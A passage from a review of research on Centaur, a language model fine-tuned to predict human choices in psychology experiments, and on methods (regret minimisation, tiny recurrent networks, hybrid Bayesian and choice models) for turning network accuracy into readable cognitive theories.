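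Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, tested whether only Centaur fits people's choices well. They gave other language models information about the structure of the task with spaceships or magic carpets, without fine-tuning them on it. Some of these models fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur. Models without fine-tuning on the task also closely matched volunteers' brain activity, which weakens Binz and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning had brought Centaur's internal activity closer to brain scans. These results make a good fit poor evidence that Centaur works like a person, though they don't prove that it works differently.

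Binz and colleagues call turning Centaur into a finished theory the next step, and they used it to improve a readable model of one experiment, which the next section describes. The objection is therefore stronger against calling Centaur a model of cognition than against using it as a predictor.

### Predicting choices and producing them

Bowers and colleagues also complain that nobody had tested Centaur severely. An experiment usually exists to detect a particular effect, and a model can have a good average score without reproducing that effect. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, looked for such effects by letting Centaur make its own choices. (AlphaFold is an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins.)

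They illustrate the problem using a game in which a player chooses repeatedly between two slot machines. One pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after 50 choices the odds swap without warning. Suppose a volunteer makes 100 choices, playing the first machine until shortly after the swap and the second from then on. A model that always gives a repeat of the last choice a 95% probability is wrong only once, when the volunteer switches, and its negative log-likelihood is an excellent 0.08. But the model doesn't use the payouts, so if it played the game itself, it would switch machines at random, about once every 20 choices.

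Centaur showed some of the same weakness. It predicted choices in this game better than Llama did, but responded only weakly to the swap when it played the game itself. In some runs it never left the first machine, and in others it seemed to choose at random. When Centaur predicts a volunteer's choices, it only has to follow the switch once it appears in the transcript, but when it plays, it has to make the switch itself.

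In this game, Namazova and colleagues compared Centaur with a simulated player that learned by the error-correction rule, not with people. They used human data for the horizon task, another game with two slot machines. After four choices that the experimenter dictates, volunteers make either one free choice or six. People explore more when they have six, because they have time to benefit from what they find out. Centaur predicted the volunteers' choices about as well as a specialised model, but when it played the game itself, it did not explore more with six free choices.

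Binz and colleagues' own simulations of the horizon task had suggested the opposite. Centaur's average reward was 54.1, close to the volunteers' 52.8, and it showed a similar preference for the machine it had less information about. The two findings may be compatible, because Centaur could explore about as much as people do on average without exploring more when it has more choices left. If so, the original check missed the effect the task is named after.

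The third test was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which Psych-101 does not include. Players must discover from feedback whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without notice. A specialised model predicted people's choices better than Centaur did and played more like people. Centaur more often stuck to an old rule and more often abandoned a correct one.

These failures matter for one of the uses Binz and colleagues propose for Centaur, which is trying out an experiment on it before recruiting people. In a new experiment, the model has no human choices to follow. Namazova and colleagues accept that a simulator need not be readable, but it must produce realistic behaviour by itself.

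### What earlier choices give away

Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, suspected that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in volunteers' previous choices. For example, if a volunteer has pressed J ten times in a row in a slot-machine game, J has probably been paying well, so a model could predict an eleventh J without using any of the payouts.

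They separated the task information from the record of choices. Centaur still beat specialised models when the transcript described no task, and on other tasks it did worse than those models when the earlier choices were missing. The first result is the stronger evidence for a shortcut. We would expect accuracy to drop without the earlier choices, since they also reveal what sort of person the model is predicting.

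In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2026) took the four tasks on which Centaur predicts people best, including the gardens task, and altered the transcripts in three ways.

| Transcript | What Centaur could still read | Tasks on which it beat the cognitive model |
|---|---|---|
| No instructions | Every problem, choice and outcome | 4 of 4 |
| Misleading instruction | Every problem, choice and outcome | 4 of 4 |
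| Choices only | The sequence of key presses | 2 of 4 |

The misleading instruction told the model always to output the letter J after the marker that comes before every choice. A model that obeyed would have predicted J every time and matched people badly. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* gives the instruction as "Please choose option A" and reports that Centaur kept choosing the correct answers, but the score measured agreement with people's choices, whether or not these were correct.

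Every alteration made Centaur significantly less accurate than it was with the full transcript. When the instructions were missing or misleading, it still beat the untuned Llama on two of the four tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues, but say their results don't invalidate the general approach.

Some of the three tests are more convincing than others. Removing the instructions proves little, because the rest of the transcript reveals most of the task. Someone who reads that a volunteer rejected a tree, got no points and would have earned 50 by planting it can work out what the volunteer is trying to do.

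The misleading instruction to press J tests obedience more than understanding. After a few lines, the transcript shows that the volunteer has pressed other keys despite the instruction, so a model predicting that volunteer's choices should not keep answering J. Critics have in effect faulted Centaur both for complying with a demand for a 1-millisecond response, which no person could meet, and for ignoring the instruction to press J, which anybody could follow.

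When the transcripts contained only choices, Centaur beat the specialised models on two tasks. It must have predicted those choices from their order alone. But four tasks are a small sample, and Liu and Ding selected them because Centaur was highly accurate on them, which may favour tasks where earlier choices are unusually informative. The specialised models were also easy to beat, for the reasons given above. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, told Live Science that the research programme "is not refuted" but that the critics had shifted the burden of proof.

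### Masking the problems and the feedback

In August 2026, Oh and Gobet published a broader test in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. They fine-tuned fourteen language models, with between 135 million and 14 billion weights, on Psych-101 and studied in detail how eight of them used the transcripts of 27 experiments.

They removed information in steps. After taking out the instructions, they replaced the content of the problems and the feedback with vague phrases such as "a shape" or "some points", and left only a minimal statement of which keys were available. The layout and all the volunteer's choices stayed in place. Finally they removed the problems and feedback altogether. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived each step:

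retention = (ln *k* − error with the altered transcript) / (ln *k* − error with the full transcript)

The errors are negative log-likelihoods, and guessing among *k* responses scores ln *k*, which is 0.693 for two responses. If a model scores 0.45 with the full transcript and 0.49 without the instructions, its retention is (0.693 − 0.49) / (0.693 − 0.45), or 0.84. A retention of 0 would mean the model does no better than guessing when the instructions are removed.

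| Transcript | Average retention | Share of the total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1.00 | |
| Without instructions | 0.84 | 12.5% |
| With problems and feedback masked | −0.12 | 75.7% |
| With choices only and minimal instructions | −0.26 | 11.7% |

After the masking, all eight models lost accuracy, and on average they did worse than guessing. A model that relied only on earlier choices, or only on those choices and the layout, would have predicted just as well as before, because the masking left both in place. The models must have been using what the volunteers saw and the feedback they received.

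The 75.7% is the masking step's share of the loss over all three steps, although Oh and Gobet's abstract describes it as the share of learned information that masking destroyed. Masking removed about 96% of the models' original advantage over guessing. Some of that advantage probably existed before fine-tuning, so neither figure measures only what fine-tuning taught the models.

The test has a weakness, though, because the masked transcripts look unlike anything in the training data. Their unfamiliarity, as well as the missing information, may have worsened the models' predictions. A model with no useful information should guess, and it can score worse than guessing only by making confident, wrong predictions. Fine-tuning another model on masked transcripts from the start would show how much the choices alone can predict.

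The averages also exaggerate bad results, because retention has no lower limit. If a model scores 0.68 with the full transcript, barely better than guessing between two responses, and 0.75 with an altered one, its retention is −4.3. A few tasks like this could drag down the average for all 27. But the drop at every step was also significant in tests that depend less on extreme values, and accuracy fell at each step in 18 of the 27 tasks.

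These results agree with the earlier ones more than the two sides' conclusions suggest. Removing the instructions reduced accuracy only slightly, as Liu and Ding had found. Earlier choices were again enough for accurate predictions on the two sequential tasks that Xie and Zhu had examined, but not on most tasks. The models seem to use earlier choices when those are informative and otherwise rely on the problems. Nobody has run the masking test on Centaur, which is five times the size of the largest model tested here, so the conclusion about Centaur is an inference from its similar training.

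Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials. This hardly changed the fine-tuned models' predictions in an experiment where volunteers pick the odd one out of three objects and each set of three is unrelated to the last. It did change their predictions in an experiment where volunteers choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, and each offer depends on the previous answer.

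A model that had learned both designs would do this, but one that ignored earlier trials in the odd-one-out task would also be unaffected by their order. With only one experiment of each kind, the shuffling test adds only a little to the evidence from masking.

### Small models and unfamiliar experiments

Oh and Gobet's other main finding, about size, comes from comparing eight of their fine-tuned models on 38 familiar tasks and on 18 experiments from a newer collection that the models had not trained on.

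| | Familiar tasks | Unseen experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight models | 0.509 | 0.788 |
| Worst of the eight models | 0.537 | 1.033 |
| Difference | 0.028 | 0.244 |
| Best model without fine-tuning | 0.647 | 0.869 |
| Fine-tuned models that beat it, out of fourteen | 14 | 3 |

On familiar tasks, the best of the eight models typically gave the volunteer's actual response only about 3% more probability than the worst did. On unseen experiments, the difference was 28%. The largest model in each family transferred best, and the benefit of size showed no sign of levelling off. Similarly, Binz and colleagues had found that Minitaur, a version of Centaur with 8 billion weights, did well on data similar to its training data but was less reliable on new experiments.

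The last row shows that a small model's excellent score on Psych-101 is a poor guide to how well it will do elsewhere. It doesn't establish that fine-tuning made the models worse at unseen experiments, because most of the fourteen are far smaller than the untuned model they were compared with, which has 14 billion weights.

A much smaller model can match Centaur's results on familiar tasks. Oh and Gobet's reproduction of Centaur scored 0.524 on the same 38 tasks, which is worse than the original study's 0.44, probably because their score counts each task equally instead of each response. A model with 600 million weights did as well as the reproduction when its adapters were large enough. More data would not have helped much, since each doubling of the number of volunteers brought a smaller gain than the one before. The smaller model needs less computing, but it is still opaque.

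Oh and Gobet suggest that the models have come close to the noise ceiling on familiar tasks, and that psychologists could use them to estimate that ceiling. If a theory scores much worse than a small fine-tuned model, it must be missing something. A theory that matches the models may still be missing something too, because all fourteen are transformers with the same kind of adapter and the same training data, and they may share a limit that a different method would overcome. Oh and Gobet acknowledge that they can't tell whether the method or the data limits the models' scores.

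### The nearest thing to a reply

Live Science asked Centaur's creators about Liu and Ding's findings, but they had not replied when it published its account. The closest they have come to a response is a study on another subject, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026). It introduces Psych-201, the newer collection from which Oh and Gobet took their unseen experiments, which contains 25.9 million responses from 208,021 volunteers.

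Their main finding is that training a language model to be a helpful assistant makes it worse at predicting human behaviour. The losses were small but consistent, averaging 0.07 to 0.14 standard deviations depending on the type of training. Namazova and colleagues compared Centaur with the assistant version of Llama, so some of Centaur's lead in prediction in their study may exist because assistant training had made Llama's predictions worse.

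To check whether further training necessarily has this effect, the team tested Centaur on experiments in Psych-201 that it had not trained on. Centaur predicted responses better than it had before fine-tuning, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). A model that had only memorised its training experiments would not have improved on new ones, so this is good evidence against the simplest version of the shortcut argument.

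The 2026 study doesn't rule out a shortcut that also works in new experiments. In many kinds of task, people tend to repeat choices that were rewarded, and a model that had learned only this could make better predictions in tasks it had never seen. Jian-Qiao Zhu, who wrote the shortcut paper with Xie, also worked on the 2026 study, but it doesn't discuss their criticism or include a test with earlier choices removed. The study also scores only predictions of the next response, so it's still unknown whether Centaur can produce realistic behaviour in these new experiments.

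## Can a network's accuracy be turned into a theory people can read?

Critics of Centaur object that it predicts choices without explaining them. Psychologists can accept this and still use such a network as a benchmark for readable theories. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, turned this idea into a procedure that uses the network to improve the theory and keeps the theory as the product:

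1. Train a network on a large set of choices and fit a simple theory to the same choices.
2. Find the cases where the theory's predictions differ most from the network's.
3. Look for something these cases have in common.
4. Add a mechanism to the theory that accounts for it, refit the theory, and repeat until it predicts about as well as the network.

"Regret" here refers to errors that the theory could have avoided.

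### Why compare a theory with a network?

Researchers usually improve a theory by looking at where it disagrees with the data, but the largest disagreements are often noise. If the true share of people who choose an option is *f*, the theory predicts *g*, and the observed share has a noise variance of σ², then on average

(observed share − *g*)² = (*f* − *g*)² + σ²

For example, if a theory predicts 40% when the truth is 30%, the true squared gap is 0.01. If only 20 people answered, the noise variance is 0.3 × 0.7 / 20, or about 0.01, which doubles the apparent squared gap. A network that is typically wrong by 3 percentage points, in a direction unrelated to the theory's error, adds only 0.0009. The network is the better guide to the theory's error once it has enough data to be more accurate than the individual observations.

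Agrawal and colleagues tried the procedure on 15 million answers from the Moral Machine, a website where people choose whom a self-driving car should kill when it can't save everyone. Their theory gives each type of character, such as a girl or a dog, a fixed value. It adds up the values on each side of the road, with a penalty for sides that the car must swerve to save and another for pedestrians crossing illegally. The theory, which has 22 parameters, predicted 75.6% of answers, compared with 76.8% for a network with over 3,000 parameters.

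The theory's prediction differed most from the data in a dilemma where a car was heading towards four people, with a dog and three cats on the other side. According to the data, 99.4% of 649 respondents sacrificed the people, while the theory predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11% and 26% of respondents made that choice, which suggests that the data were wrong. Chance can't explain the gap, since it would typically move a result based on 649 independent answers by only 1.5 points. A recording fault or repeated answers from one source would be more plausible. The network's prediction was more accurate than the recorded figure here, but a network that smooths over anomalies could also hide a real exception.

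The cases where the theory's predictions differed most from the network's were more useful. Many involved a person crossing illegally and an animal crossing legally. In one, the theory predicted that 70% of respondents would sacrifice the person, but only 30% did; the network had predicted 27%. The theory's two penalties had outweighed the difference in value between a person and an animal, so the researchers added a rule that favours people over animals. After four rounds of additions, the theory also predicted 76.8% of answers.

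Some of this success was rediscovery, because the first two patterns the researchers found, people against animals and young against old, were among six contrasts that the website's designers had built into the dilemmas. The final theory also contains two-way and three-way combinations of rules, so it is harder to understand than the original. But the procedure found subtler effects too, and Agrawal and colleagues tested three of them in experiments whose predictions they had registered in advance. For instance, when the choice was between a human and a dog, respondents saved criminals 11% to 28% less often than they saved other people. These experiments are better evidence than the improved fit because they used new respondents.

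### Choosing between rated products

The procedure normally needs a very large dataset for each experiment. Binz and colleagues proposed using Centaur as the benchmark instead, and demonstrated this on an experiment with fewer than 100 volunteers. Each volunteer compared pairs of fictitious products that four experts had each approved or rejected. The volunteers knew that the experts were right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time when they favoured one product over the other.

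The psychologists who ran the experiment had considered three strategies. People might count the approvals, add them up with weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, or follow the most reliable expert who distinguishes between the two products, a strategy known as take-the-best. Binz and colleagues prompted a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the volunteers' choices. One of the explanations it generated was that people choose the product with more approvals and use the most reliable expert to break ties.

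The researchers turned this suggestion into a formula and scored it with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is twice the total negative log-likelihood plus 2 for each adjustable parameter. The new strategy scored better than the original three, but its AIC of 181.7 was worse than Centaur's 72.5.

The researchers then examined the ten choices where Centaur's advantage was greatest. In all of them, the volunteer had chosen the product that had fewer approvals but was approved by a more reliable expert. In one case, the 90% and 60% experts approved product A, while the 80%, 70% and 60% experts approved product B. A volunteer following the suggested strategy would have picked B, by three approvals to two, but this one picked A.

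The strict rule about ties was therefore wrong, and the researchers replaced it with a blend:

score = σ × (take-the-best score) + (1 − σ) × (number of approvals)

The take-the-best score gives the experts weights of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, so each expert outweighs all the less reliable ones together. Product A has a take-the-best score of 1.125 and two approvals, while product B has a score of 0.875 and three approvals. A scores higher overall if σ is above 0.8. Fitting each volunteer's σ and a parameter for how consistently they choose lowered the AIC to 71.7, slightly better than Centaur's.

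Binz and colleagues conclude that people combine simple strategies instead of adding up weighted ratings. But the blend is itself a weighted sum of ratings, with weights of 1, 1 − σ/2, 1 − 3σ/4 and 1 − 7σ/8. At σ = 0.9 these are 1, 0.55, 0.33 and 0.21. Someone who adds up the ratings with these weights, trusting the best expert far more than the others, would make the same choices as someone who blends the strategies. The data are evidence against the weights in the original study, not against weighted adding in general. The procedure produced an accurate formula, but it didn't determine which mental process the formula describes.

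The match with Centaur is also less impressive than it looks. The researchers used only the volunteers whose choices Centaur had not trained on, probably fewer than ten people, and they scored the formula on the same choices they had fitted it to. The AIC's penalty for parameters corrects only approximately for this reuse of the data.

The example also does not show that Centaur can replace a large dataset in a new kind of experiment, because Centaur had trained on data from the other volunteers in this one. Oh and Gobet warn that the ceilings such models provide are trustworthy for the kinds of experiment in the models' training data but have not been validated for other kinds.

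### Letting a program write the theory

Looking for a pattern in the theory's failures takes human judgement. In *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) gave this job to a language model, Qwen3-32B. They wrote each of the three original strategies as a few lines of Python. The system fitted the code to each volunteer, listed the choices that Centaur predicted noticeably better, and asked Qwen3 to rewrite the code to account for them. It did this five times per run, with ten runs from each starting strategy.

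The final programs had an average AIC of 80.7, and the best reached 71.7, the same as the formula that people had found. The researchers write in the abstract that the discovered models predict at the noise ceiling. That fits the best program, which they picked from thirty runs using the same volunteers' choices, but the average program's AIC was about 8 points worse than Centaur's. More reassuringly, many of the programs independently gave extra weight to the most reliable expert. A feature that recurs across runs is less likely to be an accident of one search, although all the runs used the same data and language model.

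Other searches don't need a network as a benchmark. *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (Castro, Tomasev and colleagues, 2025) used FunSearch, an evolutionary method in which a language model writes variations on programs, and the most accurate ones are kept and varied again. In a reward-learning task, the resulting programs predicted the choices of three species better than the best handcrafted models.

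In related work on the same method, however, Castro Rivadeneira, Stachenfeld and colleagues (2025) found that a simple neural network still significantly outperformed both the programs and the classic models. The search also produced better programs when the prompt described the data and suggested a reward-learning framework. Unlike the symbolic regression used for travel flows, it therefore depended partly on existing theory.

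A search that rewards only accuracy may produce long programs that are hard to read. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* describes a newer system, DataDIVER, which therefore rewards simplicity as well as fit. The researchers reanalysed existing data and found that some of the programs' new predictions held.

AutoCog, the system in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026), goes further by collecting new data. Language-model agents argue for competing theories written as code, design experiments to distinguish the theories, and run those experiments on people. The system found that each increase in a cue's value affects choices less than the one before, and a preregistered study with new participants confirmed this.

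### Networks small enough to draw

Researchers can also use a network small enough to understand, instead of using a large one to correct a theory. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) trained gated recurrent networks with very few units to predict the choices of individual animals and people in six reward-learning tasks. Each unit holds one number that the network updates after every choice, so a network with one or two units must summarise all of an animal's experience in one or two numbers.

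In one task, two monkeys made 15,500 choices between two options. One option paid out 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the odds swapped partway through each block of 80 choices. The researchers divided the choices into ten parts, tested on each in turn, and used the other nine to train the network and choose its settings. A network with two units predicted the monkeys' choices better than any classical model and as well as larger networks.

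It is easy to plot how the state of a one-unit network changes. The state is equivalent to the animal's current preference, expressed as the log-odds of choosing the left option, where 0 means indifference. For each of the four possible outcomes (left or right, rewarded or not), the researchers plotted the change in preference against the previous preference.

The resulting curves help to distinguish theories. Under the error-correction rule, a reward from the option the monkey likes less is a surprise and changes its preference a lot. An ideal observer who knows that the odds occasionally swap would be confident about which option is better, so a single surprising reward would change its preference only slightly. One monkey's curves looked more like those of the error-correction rule, but their bend implied that the learning rate varied with the monkey's preference, which none of the classical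 models included.

The network with two units differed from the error-correction rule in how it updated values after a failure. Say a monkey values the left option at 0.6 and the right at 0.4, chooses left and gets nothing. With a learning rate of 0.2, the error-correction rule lowers the left value to 0.48. Further failures bring it towards 0, so the monkey comes to prefer the right. In the network, the left value instead drifted towards the value of the other option. In this example it would fall to 0.56 and then approach 0.4, so repeated failure would make the monkey indifferent rather than make it prefer the right. When Ji-An and colleagues added this drift to the classical model, the model predicted nearly as well as the network. The drift is now a term in a formula that people can read and test without the network.

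The method works less neatly for people. In three human tasks, with about 900 to 2,000 participants each, networks with 5 to 20 units predicted best, but 20 interacting numbers can't be drawn as a simple diagram. The researchers instead interpreted networks with three or four units, using linear regressions to approximate how each preference changes. These networks predicted better than classical models with the same number of changing quantities, but less accurately than the best networks, and a linear approximation can miss some of what they do.

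"Tiny" describes the network's memory, not its number of parameters. A network with one or two units has 40 to 80 weights, whereas the classical models had 2 to 10 parameters. The networks needed 500 to 3,000 choices from each animal to outperform the classical models, but people in these tasks made only 150 to 200. Ji-An and colleagues addressed this shortage by training a large network on everyone's choices, then training a tiny network for each individual to imitate the large network's predictions. For one mouse, this reduced the number of choices needed from 3,000 to 350.

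### How much of exploration is random?

Theories of choice usually include a noise parameter to account for whatever they can't predict. In *Random Exploration is Random* (November 2026), Luo, Xiong and colleagues used networks to test whether this noise contains structure. They combined data from 1,392 people who played the horizon task, the slot-machine game in which Centaur failed to explore more when it had more choices left. The standard model predicts the first free choice from the difference in average reward between the machines, a bonus for the less familiar machine and a preference for one side, plus noise that is larger when players have six free choices than when they have one.

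The researchers compared the models by pseudo-R²:

pseudo-R² = 1 − (model's negative log-likelihood / that of a constant guess)

The standard model scored 0.543 against 0.693 for a constant guess, which gives a pseudo-R² of 0.22. Seven networks reached 0.31 to 0.39, so some of what the standard model treats as randomness was predictable.

Accuracy on held-back games gives a clue about where the improvement came from.

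| Model | Games with one free choice | Games with six |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, same parameters for everyone | 80.7% | 73.2% |
| Networks not told who is playing | 81.1% | 73.1% |
| Standard model, fitted to each person | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Networks told who is playing | 81.9% | 75.9% |

Networks that weren't given the player's identity were hardly more accurate than the standard model. The pseudo-R² figures come from networks that were given it, so much of the structure they found may be differences between people rather than an overlooked rule of exploration. In games with one free choice, fitting the standard model separately to each person made it less accurate, probably because each person supplied too little data. Using the rest of the group's data to help estimate each person's parameters might close part of the gap between the standard model and the networks.

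A network with only two units accounted for more than half of the best network's improvement in pseudo-R², so the missing structure may be simple enough to write down. Luo and colleagues didn't examine what the networks had learned. Doing so would be the next step in turning the networks' accuracy into a theory.

Even when given each player's identity, the networks were also 6 points less accurate in games with six free choices than in the other kind of game. A gap remained when the researchers looked only at each person's first game or gave the networks information from earlier games. The researchers conclude that this is consistent with real randomness in exploration, which is more cautious than their title. Attention, boredom or where a player was looking could also explain some of the choices, but these were not recorded, so the networks could not use them.

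### Does removing an input reveal how people choose?

Critics removed parts of Centaur's transcripts to find out what the model relies on. It is tempting to use such tests to learn about people too, and to conclude that people paid little attention to rewards if a network predicts nearly as well without them. In September 2026, Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, tested this inference on simulated players whose rules were known. ("Ablation" can also mean removing parts of a network, but this study changed only its inputs.)

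In the main task, each player chose 200 times among four slot machines whose payouts drifted. In one version, players learned by the error-correction rule and chose the machine they valued most, except when they chose at random. Xie trained models on 1,000 players, then gave the models new players' choices but replaced each player's rewards with someone else's. Xie also ran the players' actual rule with the swapped rewards to find out how much the predictions should have changed.

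The response error in the table measures the mismatch. If a player's rule moves 90 percentage points of probability from one machine to another and the model moves 20 points between the same machines, the error is 0.70. A perfect response has an error of 0.

| Model | Negative log-likelihood with the true rewards | Response error |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.392 | 0.539 |
| Gated recurrent network | 0.412 | 0.501 |
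| Transformer | 0.463 | 0.592 |
| Error-correction rule | 0.556 | 0.407 |

The error-correction rule predicted the players' choices worst but responded most like the players when the rewards were replaced. Replacing them raised the negative log-likelihood by 2.07 for the players' own rule but by only 0.08 to 0.46 for the networks. The networks alone would have suggested that rewards mattered little, although only rewards and chance determined these players' choices.

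The networks could predict choices without the rewards because the volunteers' earlier choices reflect those rewards. When Xie trained Llama without rewards, it scored 0.475, far better than the 1.386 expected from guessing (lower is better). This limits what the tests on Centaur can show. A model that predicts well from earlier choices alone may be using a shortcut, but that doesn't mean the volunteers ignored the task.

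The error-correction rule had an advantage because the simulated players learned by the same rule, so the results don't show that simple models are better in general. In another task, players searched a grid where neighbouring squares gave similar rewards, a pattern the rule can't take into account. There Llama predicted better than the rule and responded more faithfully (an error of 0.368 against 0.487). Xie also trained Llama only once per condition, and used the original language model rather than Centaur.

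Scientific regret minimisation is less vulnerable to this problem because it uses only the network's predictions and then tests the theory separately. The problem is more serious for researchers who treat a network's response to altered inputs as evidence about people. Xie recommends that they first train the same kind of network on simulated players who follow a known rule, and check that it responds as those players would. Passing this check wouldn't prove that the network responds as people do, since nobody knows the rule people follow, but failing it would be a good reason not to trust the inference.

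## Can a hybrid be both readable and accurate?

Scientific regret minimisation uses a network to improve a theory and then sets the network aside. A hybrid model keeps both, in the hope that the theory will stay readable while the network adds accuracy. Its success depends on how much of the model a person can still follow and how well it predicts in conditions unlike those in its training data.

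### Starting a network from a theory

Thomas and colleagues trained their network on BEAST's predictions before training it on human choices. Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) had already tested this method in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*. They generated about 100,000 artificial gambling problems and trained a network to reproduce BEAST's prediction for each. They then trained it on human choices, in steps small enough to preserve what it had learned. If BEAST predicts that 70% of people will choose a gamble and only 60% do, training on the human choices moves the network's prediction towards 60% and also adjusts its predictions for similar gambles.

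The table gives typical errors on the 30 test problems of the 2015 competition, in percentage points.

| Model | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Network given only the problems | 27.2 |
| BEAST | 9.9 |
| Random forest given BEAST's components | 9.3 |
| Ensemble given BEAST's prediction as well | 8.4 |
| Network trained on BEAST, then on people | 7.3 |

There were far too few human data to train a network on them alone, but a network that started from BEAST beat every other model. On the 2018 problems, its mean squared error was 16% lower than the winning entry's. The paper gives 16% as the improvement over BEAST, but by its own figures that improvement is 31%. The comparison favours the network somewhat, because the team tried about 20,000 network settings after the competitions had ended and the test problems were public.

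Starting the network from BEAST improved its accuracy mainly when training data were scarce. With 1% of the choices13k training data, about 100 problems, the network that started from BEAST had a mean squared error of 0.016, against 0.039 for one that started from random weights. With all the training data, the errors were 0.00945 and 0.00947.

Starting from BEAST doesn't make the finished network readable. No part of the network corresponds to BEAST's sampling tools, and Bourgin and colleagues acknowledge giving up some interpretability. Nor does it ensure that the network will transfer to new problems or settings. The choices13k problems came from the same generator as the artificial ones, so they don't test transfer to other kinds of problems. The network that Thomas and colleagues trained on laboratory choices also started from BEAST, and it predicted online choices poorly.

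### Reading what the human data changed

If a network begins as a copy of a theory, comparing it before and after it learns from people's behaviour may show where people depart from the theory. Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, try this with Bayesian models of how people learn concepts. A Bayesian model starts with a list of possible rules and a probability for each, then raises the probability of rules that make the observed examples likely.

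In one task, volunteers see a few numbers that an unknown computer program has produced, such as 8, 48 and 80, and judge which other numbers up to 100 it might produce. The Bayesian model contains 5,084 possible rules and assumes that the program picks at random from the numbers that fit its rule. There are 12 multiples of 8 up to 100 and 50 even numbers, so the three examples have a probability of (1/12)³ under "multiples of 8" and (1/50)³ under "even numbers". This makes them 72 times as likely under "multiples of 8". Overall, the model gives that rule a probability of 89%.

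People are less sure which rule applies. After the network was trained on human answers, its predictions resembled a mixture of "multiples of 8" (26%), "ends in 8" (24%), "even numbers" (17%) and some other rules. The original model rules out "ends in 8" because one of the examples, 80, doesn't fit it. People seem willing to consider a rule that fits most but not all of the examples.

Lake and colleagues used the same design, a transformer with 30 million weights, in four case studies. In the other three, volunteers learned logical rules about sets of shapes (such as "the largest blue object"), sorted objects into two categories, or translated instructions in an invented language into sequences of colours. The table gives the total negative log-likelihood for held-out responses, so scores are comparable only within a row.

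| Case study | Bayesian model | Network copy of it | Network trained only on people | Network trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 31,333 | 31,436 | 31,465 | 28,158 |
| Logical rules | 79,023 | 77,250 | 106,926 | 69,424 |
| Categories | 5,554 | 5,601 | 5,925 | 5,261 |
| Instructions | not calculated | 466 | 1,654 | 344 |

Training on both was best every time. The shortcut that critics suspect in Centaur can't explain this, because these networks see the correct answers to earlier problems but not the volunteers' own earlier choices. (There is a small exception in the study of logical rules, where the network sees up to four of the volunteers' responses to the current set of shapes.)

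Some tests went beyond predicting new volunteers' behaviour in a familiar experiment. In the category task, the researchers trained a network on one laboratory's data and tested it on a study that another team published six years later. The network achieved 88% of the improvement that training on the later study's own data would have brought. In the instruction task, the network learned from 166 people using eight sets of rules, then predicted how other people would use a ninth set. For logical rules, the network also improved on 11 concepts missing from its human training data, but this test was less independent because the researchers had used those concepts to decide when to stop training.

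The networks also reproduced some human mistakes, but not in the same proportions. In the instruction task, people often translated each word into exactly one colour. This mistake made up 24% of people's errors and 10% of the network copy's, but 44% after training on people. Another common mistake was keeping the colours in the order of the words when a rule required reversing them. It made up 23% of people's errors on the relevant items and 7% of the network's.

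The finished network's readability depends on the method that describes its answers as a mixture of the original rules. Lake and colleagues checked this method on the network copy, where it identified the right mathematical rule in 97% of cases. But unlike the copy's answers, those of the network trained on people may not come from these rules. The method also explains the network's answers after the fact, so Rudin's objection applies. The researchers acknowledge that the method could miss rules absent from the original list.

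In a further test, the researchers refitted only the probabilities of the 5,084 rules to human answers, and the Bayesian model predicted no better than before. This suggests that people don't simply favour different rules from the ones the theory favours. When the researchers also let each rule assign any probability to any number, the model achieved 82% of the network's improvement. This version had 518,569 adjustable numbers, and a rule labelled "multiples of 8" no longer had to mean multiples of 8. Most of the gain was therefore possible without a transformer, but only with changes that made the rules' names unreliable.

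### Adding a learned term to an equation

Instead of letting a network change everything, a modeller can keep an equation and let the network supply one of its terms. Transport economists have developed this design furthest, for predicting whether someone will travel by car, train or another mode. Their standard model, the multinomial logit, gives each option a score called its utility and converts the utilities into probabilities with a softmax function. Sifringer, Lurkin and Alahi (2018), in *Enhancing Discrete Choice Models with Representation Learning*, added a network's output to the utility:

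utility = β_time × time + β_cost × cost + β_freq × interval between departures + network(everything else)

They fitted it to a 1998 Swiss survey about Swissmetro, a proposed high-speed underground railway. Respondents were choosing an option that nobody had built, much as in the planner's problem with the metro station. The network's inputs included age, income, luggage, and the trip's purpose, origin and destination.

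The ratio of the first two coefficients is the value of time, the amount a traveller would pay to save a minute. The fitted values were −1.769 for time and −1.671 for cost, in units of 100 minutes and 100 Swiss francs, so

value of time = 1.769 / 1.671 = 1.06 francs a minute, or about 64 francs an hour

An engineer can use this figure to judge whether a faster line is worth building, without looking inside the network. The ordinary logit model's coefficients, −1.34 and −0.695, imply a value of time of about 116 francs an hour. The paper's table prints the inverse ratios, 0.94 for the hybrid and 0.52 for the ordinary model, which makes the value of time appear to rise when the network is added. The hybrid also predicted better, typically giving the respondent's actual choice a probability of 54%, against 45% for the ordinary model.

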